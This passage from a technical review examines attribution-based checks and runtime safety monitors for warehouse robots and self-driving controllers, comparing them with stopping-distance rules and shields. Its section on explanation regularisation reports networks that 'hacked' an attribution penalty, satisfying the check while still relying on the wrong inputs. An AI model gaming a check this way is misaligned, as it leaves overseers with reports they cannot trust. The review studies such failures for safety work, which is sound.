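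*Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (2024), by the same three researchers, gives illustrative numbers for the car. The combination of pedestrian and dogs gets 0.5, the pedestrian 0.25, the dogs 0.15 and other objects 0.1. The low figure for dogs shows the fault even in an ordinary test situation with a person present.

They add that an automated function could replace the human tester. A dominance rule could be that function. It would accept an explanation when the chosen feature leads by the margin, and it would prefer whichever of two explanations gives that feature the larger lead. But it would suit the dog example badly, where the fault is that dogs rank third. A rule requiring dogs to rank first would probably reject the intended reward too, since pedestrians matter just as much.

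The 2023 experiments used five small simulated worlds whose training data contained a misleading coincidence or left something out. The table gives the average reward in new test environments when the tester compared pairs of explanations.

| World and fault in the training data | No explanations | Signed gradients | Absolute gradients | LIME | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaterWorld: water always in the same squares | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
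| DogWalk: no dogs without people | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.01 | −2.00 |
| LavaLand: no lava at all | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 | −2.50 |
| AVNav: roads with good phone signal also had more accidents | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −5.07 | −3.58 |
| CoinRush: coins and enemies in fixed colours | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 | 29.34 |

WaterWorld most resembles the warehouse case, because the agent could attribute a bad outcome to either the water or its location. Checking explanations raised the agent's result in WaterWorld from −6.33 to the best possible. More recordings would not have done the same, since accuracy stopped improving after 128 ranked pairs in the worlds with simple rewards and 1,024 in the others.

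In DogWalk, explanations that used absolute values showed that dogs mattered but not whether the car should stop for them, and the result was far worse than with no explanations.

The experiments test the method under favourable conditions. The tester's feedback is always accurate, and in the first three worlds the reward is a weighted sum. The gradients of a weighted sum are its weights, so a tester who supplies the correct attributions has supplied the reward. Pairwise comparisons provide less information about the reward, and the experiments used 64 of them for the simple rewards and 256 for the others. The method also does not check the controller, which can be trained on the right reward and still learn to earn it by relying on its position in the aisle.

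*Masked IRL* (2025) replaces the tester with a language model, which lists the inputs that matter for a task. Training then penalises a reward that changes with any input not on the list. On simulated and real robots, the method outperformed earlier ones that learn from demonstrations and language, while using up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations. If the language model leaves out an input that matters, the penalty trains the robot to ignore that input.

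### Learning where human drivers look

Eye tracking is another way to find out which parts of a scene should matter. In *AEGIS*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded 1.2 million frames of 20 people driving in a virtual-reality simulator, for 600 minutes in total. The six scenarios were following a car that might brake abruptly, turning left across traffic, and four in which parked or passing vehicles hid a pedestrian or another car.

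They trained one network to predict where people look, then used it to guide the attention layer of a second network, which controlled the throttle and brake. The second network's training loss was

$$L=L_{\pi}+0.05\,L_{\text{KL}}+0.1\,L_{\text{TTC}}$$

where the first term is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, the second grows as the attention weights depart from the predicted human gaze, and the third is the error in an estimate of the time to collision. The gaze term applied only to the first 500 training steps. The unguided controller had the same design without that term. A third controller began by imitating the human drivers and then continued with reinforcement learning.

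The researchers tested each controller in the simulated town where it was trained and in one not used in its training. A run counted as a success if the car reached its destination without a collision.

| | Car following: training town | Car following: new town | Left turn: training town | Left turn: new town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided by gaze | 64% | 62% | 71% | 65% |
| Unguided | 35% | 18% | 71% | 33% |
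| Imitation first | 69% | 46% | 73% | 23% |

The left turn poses the same problem as the warehouse. The guided and unguided controllers performed equally well in the town where they were trained, but differently in a new town. The attention maps suggest this is because, during training, the guided controller attended to the oncoming car while the unguided one attended to the pavement beside the road.

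The figures are averages over five training runs, and results varied widely between runs. If the reported spreads are standard deviations across those runs, the gap between the guided and unguided controllers in the new town is only about 1.6 times its standard error in each scenario. Chance could plausibly produce one such gap, though it's less likely to produce two in the same direction.

In the tests with hidden pedestrians and cars, the average success rate over the four scenarios was 75% with human gaze maps, 56% without guidance and 51% with random maps. The benefit therefore came from what the gaze maps highlighted and not just from the extra term in the loss. Maps that an algorithm generated without human data reached 72%, so eye tracking may not be worth the effort.

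Even the guided controller failed in more than a third of the car-following runs in the new town. In one collision on a bend, its attention stayed on the corner while it hit the car ahead. In another, it braked at once but was already too close. All the driving was simulated, and the controller didn't steer.

*GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) added a gaze penalty to imitation learning and tested it with a misleading cue. The researchers recorded 1,160 minutes of people playing 15 Atari games, then trained agents on two versions of the recordings, one of which showed the player's previous action on the screen. An agent can copy that action and look competent in training without learning the game. The penalty raised scores over plain imitation by an average of 13.0% without the cue and 27.1% with it.

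The larger gain with the cue suggests that the penalty partly changed what the agents relied on. According to the published scores, the cue lowered the unguided agents' scores by about 30% on average and the guided agents' scores by about 22%. In the game *DemonAttack*, the losses were nearly the same, at 64% and 61%. In simulated driving, gaze improved the results by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on new ones. If the penalty had mainly prevented memorisation, the gain should have been larger on the new routes.

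### Attributing a plan to driving rules

The hardest choice in a dominance rule is often which input should dominate. Ye, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Explain While Planning*, avoid it by attributing a car's plan to rules instead of inputs. Their planner is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a path for the next few seconds. Training normally makes it imitate expert drivers. They added six costs, for breaking rules about collisions, lanes, speed limits, physical feasibility, comfort and progress towards the goal:

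$$L=L_{\text{imitation}}+0.004\sum_{i=1}^{6}w_i\,\tilde J_i$$

Here *J̃* is the rescaled cost of breaking rule *i*, and *w* is its weight, which is largest for collisions. The collision cost grows when the gap to another road user is smaller than

$$d_{\text{safe}}=0.5+0.8\,c+\frac{c^2}{8}$$

where *c* is the speed in metres per second at which the gap is closing. At 10 metres per second the safe gap is 21 metres, and at 2 it's 2.6 metres. A vehicle 8 metres behind another would therefore break the rule in the first case and satisfy it in the second. Speed and distance enter together, so nobody has to decide which of them should dominate.

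Ye and colleagues tested the planner on nuPlan, a benchmark that simulates traffic from recorded drives. Scores are out of 100, and each cell shows the original planner's score, then the score of the version with rules.

| Set of scenarios | Overall | Avoiding collisions | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| val14 | 82.70 → 81.37 | 92.98 → 94.01 | 96.60 → 94.90 |
| test14-random | 82.82 → 84.48 | 94.06 → 96.36 | 97.70 → 96.93 |
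| test14-hard | 68.94 → 70.62 | 86.95 → 92.10 | 92.65 → 90.07 |

The collision score improved on all three sets, most on the hard one, but the car made slightly less progress. Some of the gain came from further training. On the hard set, the same training without the rules raised the score to 88.42, so the rules account for about 3.7 of the 5.2 points gained.

The attribution for each rule, which they call its pressure, is the size of the cost's gradient with respect to the planned path *X*:

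$$g_i=\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{D}\,\lVert\nabla_X J_i\rVert^2}$$

where *D* is the number of coordinates in the path. It measures how strongly the rule would bend the plan if it could. Calculating it exactly nearly doubles the planning time, from 251 to 465 milliseconds, so a small extra network estimates it with no measurable delay.

They checked these attributions first by comparing the estimate with the exact calculation. Both ranked the same rule first in 71% to 72% of frames, so a check that relies on the estimate's top-ranked rule would use the wrong one more than a quarter of the time. They then tested whether estimated collision pressure predicted collisions. On val14, frames in the top tenth for pressure were 1.6 times as likely as the average frame to be followed by a collision within two seconds. The correlation between pressure and later collision risk was 0.16, and it vanished when they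 shuffled the frames in time. The signal is real but far too weak to trigger a stop. They leave tests that change something and observe the effect to future work.

Neither check could reveal a memorised route. The exact pressure depends only on the final path and the scene, so two planners that produce the same path get the same numbers, even if one responds to the obstacle and the other to a remembered corner. High collision pressure also means something different from a high attribution for distance. The pressure is close to zero when the plan keeps well clear of other cars, so a rule requiring it to dominate near obstacles would reject the best plans.

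### When the score becomes the target

Training a controller to satisfy an attribution score may change its explanations more than its behaviour, as with the robot and the mark in the aisle.

The clearest evidence that this happens in practice comes from text. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained networks to judge whether film reviews were positive, with a penalty if the attributions missed the words that people had marked as reasons. Penalising the attention weights in the network's top layer raised their match with the marked words from 35.6 to 78.6. But the match barely changed, from 58.5 to 58.4, when they measured it with a method that the penalty hadn't used, which follows information through the whole network.

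Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the networks "hacked" the penalty. Only the top layer had to satisfy it, so the lower layers could still use any word. When they used an attribution that covers all the layers and drove the penalty down, the other methods' scores rose too, one of them from 58.5 to 76.9. The networks' reliance had probably changed this time, but the classification score fell from 94.4 to 91.1.

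The networks with the hacked penalty also did slightly better on unfamiliar kinds of review, so better performance in new conditions doesn't prove that a network's reasons improved. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019) reports something similar for images. Penalties on attributions improved performance when the test data differed from the training data and reduced it when the two were similar. On real data, the models that performed best when the data changed weren't the ones with the best attributions.

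This weakens the explanation of the driving results more than the results themselves, since the guided cars did crash less often in new towns. Zhuang and colleagues compared attention maps from the same layer that they had trained to resemble human gaze, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues penalised only the last image-processing layer. Ferreira and colleagues found this kind of local target easy to hack. The random maps in the first study and the planted cue in the second are better evidence because they test behaviour. They suggest that guidance reduces reliance on the wrong inputs but doesn't remove it.

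*SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses attributions at every training update to weight the inputs when the algorithm compares situations. The weights come from the system's own estimates of future reward. If those estimates depend on a memorised position, the weighting could strengthen that dependence.

An engineer who wants to use a dominance rule as a check should therefore keep its attribution method out of training. Using Shapley values would reveal the problem in the robot with the mark in the aisle, because they give position 0.7 of the credit while the gradient gives it none. If the developer keeps retraining until the Shapley check also passes, the check gradually stops offering that protection, because it has become another training target. Moving the box and counting collisions is harder to game, provided the new box positions weren't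 used in training.

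## Testing whether a check on reasons catches unsafe decisions

There is no list of correct attributions for a trained controller, so engineers have to test a dominance rule by planting faults in some controllers and checking whether it detects them. Researchers have run similar tests on image classifiers and simulated cars, but not on this exact rule.

### Planting the faults

For the warehouse robot, a test could run as follows:

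1. Train three groups of 20 controllers with the same network design and the same amount of practice. "Blind" controllers can't use the distance reading. "Shortcut" controllers can, but the box always stands at the same spot. "Sound" controllers practise with the box in random places.
2. Confirm each fault from behaviour before computing any attributions. Move the box and see whether the robot hits it, then remove the box and see whether the robot still stops at the old spot. Drop any controller that doesn't clearly belong in its group.
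3. Use a few controllers from each group to choose the baseline, margin and applicability condition, then leave those controllers out of the test.
4. Run the others through simulated drives with the box in its usual place, in new places and absent. Run each drive twice, with and without the monitor's interventions.
5. Count the missed hazards (collisions without an alarm early enough to prevent them), the false alarms (alarms in drives that would have ended safely anyway) and the running time lost to interventions.

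The blind controllers can be used to test the attribution method because distance can't influence their commands. Distance should therefore receive an attribution of zero, though the conditional method may still assign it a nonzero value.

The shortcut controllers need two separate scores. The earlier warehouse robot, for example, relies mostly on its position in the aisle. When the box is in its usual spot, the robot stops safely, but the rule raises an alarm. If the box is at the aisle's entrance instead, the robot brakes at only 0.1, and distance gets all the credit because position is at its baseline. If the rule's margin is 0.05, the robot satisfies it while driving into the box, and also satisfies a rule that requires distance to have half the total credit.

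The alarm at the usual spot is correct if the check is meant to find faulty controllers, but it is a false alarm if the check is meant to predict unsafe decisions. A rule could therefore work well in the workshop and badly on a moving robot, and a single accuracy figure would not show the difference.

The test also needs many dangerous drives. If the rule misses none of 300, an engineer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1% of similar drives. The drives should involve many different controllers, because 300 drives with one network provide little evidence of how well the rule works with another.

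### Rare hazards and false alarms

Hazards are much rarer in a working warehouse than in a test designed to produce them. This table uses invented numbers for a rule that catches 90% of unsafe approaches to a box and raises an alarm at 5% of safe ones. Each false alarm stops the robot for 30 seconds.

| Unsafe approaches in 10,000 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false | Time lost to false alarms |
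|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (a test set) | 4,500 | 500 | 250 | 5% | 2.1 hours |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 495 | 85% | 4.1 hours |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | about 500 | 98% | 4.2 hours |

The rule is equally good in all three rows. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09% for half of the alarms in the last row to be correct.

A rule can be worth having even if 98% of its alarms are false. In the last row, the rule prevents nine collisions and causes 500 needless stops, provided the alarms come early enough, so it is worthwhile if a collision is worse than about 56 needless stops. That is plausible for a slow robot that restarts by itself, but less so if a person has to walk over to restart it each time, or if people learn to ignore the alarms.

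### Planted cues in image models

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted cues in the training images for classifiers of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. One cue was a hospital tag, added to every training X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty. The others were a striped pattern and a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue moved more than 85% of other images into the cue's class, and as sound if none of the cues moved more than 10%. An engineer could use the same score in step 2 of the robot test.

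They then compared attribution maps with an ideal map that marked only the cue, on a scale where 1 means identical and two random images score close to 0. For hand X-rays with the tag, the faulty models' maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the attribution method. The sound models hardly used the tag, but their maps still scored between 0.46 and 0.61. If attributions on a robot behaved the same way, a dominance rule could reject sound controllers for relying on a landmark that they ignore. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

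Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to use explanations to decide whether to recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among people who received no warning about possible cues, the median rating for a faulty model was 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation and 4 with none. A warning lowered the median to 2 for people using a method that tests named concepts, but the median stayed at 3 for people looking at attribution maps.

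Someone who writes a dominance rule falls between these two groups, because they know which input should matter but not which cue might replace it. The rule can still detect the cue if it is one of the controller's listed inputs, such as position. But a diffuse cue like the blur, perhaps the lighting at one end of the aisle, may not belong to any single input.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that these similarity measures are hard to interpret. In their simple test, perfect maps and maps of pure noise received nearly the same scores, both 0.96 or above.

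They instead trained a second classifier to tell from an explanation whether it came from a faulty or a sound model. For each planted cue, they trained 100 models of each kind, using 70 of each to train the classifier and the rest to test it. On one set of simple shapes, the classifier was right for 80% of attribution maps when the cue was a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise over the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing. It even scored 84% to 90% on images that belonged to the cue's class but didn't contain the cue.

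Attributions therefore contain information about a model's faults that people often can't see, and a rule that only checks which input ranks first would probably miss some of it too. But the classifier learned from models with the same planted cue, so only people looking at the maps didn't know about the cue. An engineer could train a classifier to recognise reliance on aisle position, but it might still miss reliance on lighting.

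### Warnings from attention maps

*ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) came closer to a runtime test by using attributions to predict when a simulated car would leave the road. The car steered with DAVE-2, a network that turns camera images into steering angles. For each image, the tool added random noise to 20 copies of it, computed the gradient of the steering angle for each copy, and averaged the gradients into an attention map.

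The tool then reduced each map to one number. One version used the map's average brightness, another used the change in average brightness since the previous map, and a third used the error a network trained on normal maps made when reconstructing the new one. The tool raised an alarm when the number exceeded a threshold, set so that about 5% of normal driving would trigger it.

Stocco and colleagues tested the tool on 349 failures. About a third happened in bad weather or darkness, conditions missing from the network's training data. The others came from 20 laps with networks that had been deliberately damaged, for instance by mislabelling some of the training images. The version based on changes in brightness predicted 98% of failures three seconds ahead, and 44% of its alarms were correct. SelfOracle, the tool from *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) that looks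 for unusual camera images, predicted 75% of failures, and 27% of its alarms were correct.

ThirdEye checks whether the attributions are unusual, not whether the right input dominates them. If the network's attention moved from the road to the trees and the total brightness stayed the same, neither brightness score would change. A network that had always steered by the trees would also look normal if the threshold came from its own driving.

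Stocco and colleagues counted false alarms on sunny laps with the undamaged network. In the tests of damaged networks, a tool could therefore get a perfect score by raising an alarm whenever a damaged network was driving, without predicting when it would leave the road. A test of a dominance rule should also count false alarms raised while faulty controllers are driving safely.

In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) retested ThirdEye, which Tonella and Stocco had helped develop, on 265 failures from the same three sets of simulations. They also tested ensembles, groups of networks with the same design and training data but different random starting points. An ensemble raises an alarm when its members disagree too much about the steering angle. The figures are averages for warnings given one to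 three seconds before a failure.

| Method | Failures predicted | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye | 88% | 24% |
| SelfOracle | 79% | 60% |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 94% | 78% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 94% | 96% |

ThirdEye still predicted more failures than SelfOracle, but three quarters of its alarms were now false, and it was by far the slowest method. Grewal and colleagues matched the time windows to each simulation's real frame rate and gave every method its best threshold. The 2022 comparison had used one threshold for both tools. ThirdEye's earlier lead in precision therefore seems to have depended on the settings.

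In *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), a second network predicted a steering model's errors better from attention maps than from the camera images. But to be worth using, a dominance rule would have to catch unsafe decisions that an ensemble of five networks misses, because the ensemble needs no attributions and no choice of dominant input.

A check on reasons might catch unsafe decisions that an ensemble of controllers misses when every member has learned the same shortcut. Suppose five warehouse controllers train with a box that is always in the same spot. If they learn to rely on different blends of distance and position, their braking will differ once the box moves, and the disagreement will trigger an alarm. If all five rely on position alone, they will agree, and the robot will hit the box without an alarm. The planted-fault test should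 therefore include an ensemble of shortcut controllers for comparison.

### A car's stated reason and its planned path

Some newer driving models write down a reason before they act. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) tested whether a monitor could detect danger by comparing that reason with the car's planned path. They used Alpamayo 1.5, an open model from Nvidia that writes a sentence such as "Keep distance to the lead vehicle" and then plans the next 6.4 seconds of driving.

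The researchers collected 150 pairs of reasons and paths from simulated scenes and first judged the reasons by hand. Fifty reasons were unreliable, mostly because they mentioned something that wasn't there or wasn't clearly visible. Among the other 100 pairs, people judged 26 paths inconsistent with the stated reason and 9 paths unsafe. Seven of the 9 unsafe paths were inconsistent, compared with 19 of the 91 safe ones.

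The automatic monitors used a language model to rate, from 1 to 5, how consistent the stated reason was with the path. The best monitor also received the path's position relative to the lane, so that following a bend didn't look like changing lanes. The table compares this monitor with people's judgements and simpler monitors.

| Monitor | Unsafe paths flagged (of 9) | Safe paths flagged (of 91) |
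|---|---|---|
| People judging consistency | 7 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with lane positions | 7 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 without lane positions | 5 | 28 |
| Matching of fixed phrases to movements | 2 | 20 |
| Alarm if another road user is within two seconds' reach | 4 | 33 |
| SelfOracle, simpler version | 3 | 16 |

Inconsistency is clearly related to danger here, but the estimates are rough. With only nine unsafe paths in the table, the true share of unsafe paths that are inconsistent could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 97%. The table also includes only paths whose reasons were hand-picked as reliable, which leaves out 8 of the 17 unsafe paths in the full collection. If only one path in 1,000 were unsafe and the best monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about one alarm in 250 would be correct.

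Requiring repeated alarms improves precision but catches fewer cases. With a smaller language model as the judge, requiring two inconsistent plans in a row raised the share of correct alarms from 58% to 88% but lowered the share of inconsistent paths caught from 88% to 60%. These figures measure detection of inconsistent paths, not dangerous ones. Designers of a dominance monitor would face the same tradeoff.

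This monitor and a dominance rule both check for a mismatch between a decision and its reason, but Yu and colleagues' monitor compares a sentence with a path, while a dominance rule uses attributions. Suppose a car writes that it is slowing for the vehicle ahead, and it does slow down, but only because it recognises the corner. The car passes the consistency check because the sentence and the path agree, but a dominance rule might catch it. Now suppose a car writes that it will stop but only slows down a little, entirely because of the distance reading. It would satisfy the dominance rule and fail the consistency check.

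A written reason may also have little to do with how a model decides. Yu and colleagues cite a study, *VLADriveBench*, in which reasoning affected the actions of Alpamayo 1.5 but not those of another driving model, ORION. Even if a sentence influences Alpamayo's path, it doesn't show which sensor readings produced that sentence.

They tested the monitors only on recorded plans, so nobody knows yet whether acting on the alarms would make the car safer.

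### Safety gained and running time lost

To find out whether alarms make a machine safer, researchers have to include what the machine does after each one. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures for this:

$$\text{safety gain}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[S_{\text{monitored}}(x_i)-S_{\text{unmonitored}}(x_i)\bigr]$$

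$$\text{residual hazard}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[S_{\text{perfect}}(x_i)-S_{\text{monitored}}(x_i)\bigr]$$

$$\text{availability cost}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[M_{\text{unmonitored}}(x_i)-M_{\text{monitored}}(x_i)\bigr]$$

*S* measures the safety of what follows situation *x*, *M* measures progress on the machine's job, and "perfect" means a system that makes no errors. If a collision scores 0 and a safe approach scores 1, the last row of the invented table has a safety gain of 0.0009 and a residual hazard of 0.0001. These two values add up to 0.001, the hazard without a monitor.

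The result depends heavily on how the researcher defines *S* and *M*. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car with an emergency brake and a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars. They ran the scene 53 times with faults such as smoke, sun flare or missing patches in the camera image. A monitor stopped the car if the image had too little contrast or if detected objects appeared implausibly from one frame to the next. They scored the monitor first on whether it detected the vision system's errors and then on whether it prevented accidents.

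| What the score counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors detected | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents prevented | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

By the first score, the monitor dealt with three quarters of the hazard with little loss. By the second, it prevented about four of eight accidents but cut the car's running time by 80%. The first score counts a false alarm as one lost frame, but in the simulation a false alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. A dominance rule that looks good when scored on separate decisions from a log could do just as badly once it controls the brakes.

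False alarms can also reduce safety. In another of their examples, a monitor checks emergency landing sites for a drone. Rejecting a good site may leave no other safe one, so the monitor's safety gain was 0.805 when they scored it on individual sites but only 0.108 when they scored the site finally chosen. Similarly, a false alarm that causes a stop on a motorway could be dangerous.

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, used the same three measures to test a monitor made of readable rules. The rules use conditions such as weather, road type, time of day and image brightness, rather than attributions, to predict whether a car's object detector will miss something. Training on driving photographs produced ten rules, two of which marked their conditions as unreliable. One of these covered some very dark images of city streets on clear nights.

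For missed objects in the car's path, the results were as follows.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable rules | 0.0000 | 0.0050 | 0.032 |
| Neural network | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.769 |
| Random alarms | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.431 |

Salvi and colleagues conclude that their monitor improves safety while keeping the car available, and they attribute the low gain to having already excluded the worst conditions. The table supports only the availability claim. The readable rules caught none of the dangerous misses, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would match their safety gain without reducing availability. The neural network caught about 85% of the misses but also raised an alarm on most safe images.

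The figures are also inconsistent. Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor, because the detector and images are the same, but the totals range from 0.0038 to 0.0057.

The test was probably too small to judge the readable rules. It used roughly 2,300 images, so a residual hazard of 0.0050 corresponds to about 11 dangerous misses. A monitor that raised alarms at random on 3% of the images would also have about a 70% chance of catching none of them.

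## How rules on distance and action compare

The main alternative to a dominance rule compares the gap ahead with the distance the robot needs to stop, and brakes if the gap is too short, however the controller chose its action. This check uses no attributions, only two sensor readings and one line of arithmetic, so a dominance rule is worth the extra work only if it catches something the check misses.

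### The stopping-distance rule

The distance a vehicle needs to stop is

$$D=v\,t+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where *v* is its speed, *t* the delay before the brakes take hold and *a* the deceleration. The first term is the reaction distance and the second is the braking distance.

At 10 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the delivery vehicle travels 5 metres during the delay and 10 while braking, so it needs 15 metres to stop. The rule is therefore to brake fully whenever a stationary obstacle is less than 15 metres away. If the vehicle waited until the gap was 8 metres, it would travel 5 metres before braking began and hit the obstacle at about 8.4 metres per second.

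The required gap increases quickly with speed. With the same delay and brakes, a robot moving at 1 metre per second needs only 0.6 metres. A fixed limit of 2 metres would stop that robot much earlier than necessary and leave the delivery vehicle far too little room to stop.

A moving vehicle ahead also needs distance to stop, so the rule can subtract its braking distance from the required gap. If both vehicles travel at 10 metres per second and brake equally hard, their braking distances cancel and a gap of 5 metres is enough. If the one in front can brake at 8 metres per second squared, it stops in 6.25 metres and the gap has to be at least 8.75 metres. The delivery vehicle's 8-metre gap is therefore safe under the first assumption but not the second.

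The result of a dominance rule depends on its baseline, much as the result of a distance rule depends on the braking figure it uses. Engineers can measure braking on a test track and use the cautious figure, but no experiment shows which baseline is correct.

The formula could also improve the condition that determines when a dominance rule applies. When the delivery vehicle approaches a stationary obstacle at 10 metres per second, its 10-metre condition takes effect 5 metres too late. A condition such as "gap under 1.5 times the stopping distance" would adjust to the vehicle's speed.

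### Shields computed from a model of the world

A stopping-distance rule handles one obstacle straight ahead. A car that can also change lanes has several actions to compare, and an action that looks safe now may leave the car with no safe action a second later. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* computes a shield for such cases from a world model, which lists every possible state, the actions available in each, and the probability of each state that could follow.

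The risk of a state is the probability of breaking a safety requirement within *h* steps even if the agent always takes the safest action. The risk of taking action *a* in state *s* is then

$$\text{risk}(s,a,h)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\;\text{risk}(s',h-1)$$

where *s′* is a possible next state. The software calculates this for every state and action before the machine runs, and the user sets the highest acceptable risk. Each state then belongs to one of four classes.

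| Class | Meaning | Actions the shield allows |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Every action is within the limit | All |
| Critical | Some actions exceed the limit | Those within it |
| Dangerous | Every action exceeds the limit, but nothing has gone wrong yet | The one with the lowest risk |
| Unsafe | The machine has already broken the requirement | None |

In one example, a car is at position 3 and an object is at position 7. If the car keeps its speed, it will be at position 5 after the next step and will then hit the object even if it brakes. The shield therefore blocks "keep speed" and allows only braking. According to the decision tree that sorts the states, this one is critical because the object is between 3 and 10 metres away. Another tree shows that keeping speed would have been safe at 5 metres or more. If the operator asks for more detail, the software shows the steps that lead from the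 blocked action to the collision.

The trees are useful because a shield is otherwise a huge lookup table. The paper reports these sizes for a simulated highway, measured in table entries for the shield and nodes for the trees.

| Highway | Shield | One tree for everything | Tree that classifies states | Average tree for actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
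| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |

The tree that classifies states reproduces the shield's classes exactly, so an engineer who reads it knows when the shield will restrict the car. Attributions for a neural network are not guaranteed to be exact. However, the tree explains only the shield, not the controller, which could be steering by a memorised wall.

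The highway shield allows no risk. If the model is correct and the car starts in a state with at least one safe action, the shield ensures that it always has one. This guarantee requires knowing the true state and every possible next state. The simulated car travels at 20 to 29 metres per second and can't stop, so the shield's 20-metre safe distance doesn't protect it from hitting a stationary vehicle on a blocked road. Under the earlier assumptions, stopping from 20 metres per second would take 50 metres.

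Model size is another limit. Adding one lane to the variable-speed highway made the shield 65 times larger, although computing it still took only 50 seconds. A model with a separate entry for every combination of 180 laser readings would be impossible to compute, so engineers must reduce the scene to a few quantities, such as the distance to the nearest vehicle in each lane. The trees also work best when a person supplies such quantities. Nobody has yet tested whether the trees help operators.

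### Rules written by hand for a driving system

Engineers without a world model can write the rules themselves. *AgentSpec* (2025), by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, describes a language for such rules. Each rule names a triggering event, a condition to check and a response. They used it with Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software.

The collision rule applies when the vehicle in front is closer than 10 metres. It sets Apollo's following and stopping distances to 10 metres, its distance for giving way to 15 metres and its overtaking distance to 20 metres. Apollo still plans the path, so the car can slow smoothly instead of making an emergency stop.

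Wang and colleagues tested six rules in eight scenarios in which Apollo had broken traffic laws, for example by entering a junction on a red light or turning across oncoming traffic. With the rules, the car complied in every run, which shows that they work on the faults they target. The test didn't measure how often the rules would slow the car needlessly on ordinary drives.

In an experiment with a household robot, hand-written rules cut the share of hazardous instructions it carried out to zero in all ten categories of hazard, from as much as 79% without them. With the rules, its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking a condition took about 1.1 milliseconds, compared with about 69 milliseconds for one Deep SHAP explanation of the TurtleBot3's controller.

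Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write the driving rules, which prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios. Two of the three failures involved traffic lights. In the third, the rule limited the car's speed in fog or rain only in the fast lane. One of the successful rules made the car stop suddenly for any obstacle within five metres. With the braking figures used above, a car travelling at 5 metres per second needs exactly that distance to stop, so the rule acts too late at higher speeds and too early at lower ones.

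### Slower around people, but no farther away

A rule on a single quantity can be misleading even when the robot obeys it. Bae, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation*, tested whether robots in simulated kitchens are more careful around some obstacles than others. They placed 18 obstacles in the same positions on the same routes, for 625 tasks. Robots should be most careful around people and animals, less so around fragile objects such as a vase, and least around sturdy ones such as a bin.

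In one set of experiments, a language model wrote a program for each task. The program gave every obstacle a minimum clearance and a surrounding zone in which the robot should slow down. In the original method, the slow zone never had an effect. The program put it around the wrong object in 65% of tasks, and in almost all the others the zone was too small to reach the robot's path.

Bae and colleagues tried to fix this in three steps. The model first chose the clearance, then a matching speed and slow-zone size, and finally wrote the program. If the slow zone was still too small, software enlarged it. The table gives averages for tasks that every method completed without a collision. The ratio of speed to distance should be lowest around people and animals.

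| | People and animals | Fragile objects | Sturdy objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed divided by distance, original method | 1.04 | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| Speed divided by distance, three steps | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Closest approach, original method | 44 cm | 48 cm | 35 cm |
| Closest approach, three steps | 41 cm | 54 cm | 31 cm |
| Clearance requested, three steps | 51 cm | 36 cm | 29 cm |

A score from −1 (fully reversed) to 1 (fully correct) measures how well each quantity followed the expected order. The score rose from 0.52 to 0.89 for the average ratio of speed to distance, but fell from 0.49 to 0.31 for the closest approach. The robot moved much more slowly around people but passed them slightly closer than before.

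The model had specified the right clearances, as the last row shows. Four fragile objects on tables caused most of the reversal. The robot had to avoid the whole table, so it stayed about 60 centimetres from the object whatever clearance the program specified. The path planner also searched for the shortest route outside the clearance boundary, and this search did not reward leaving more room.

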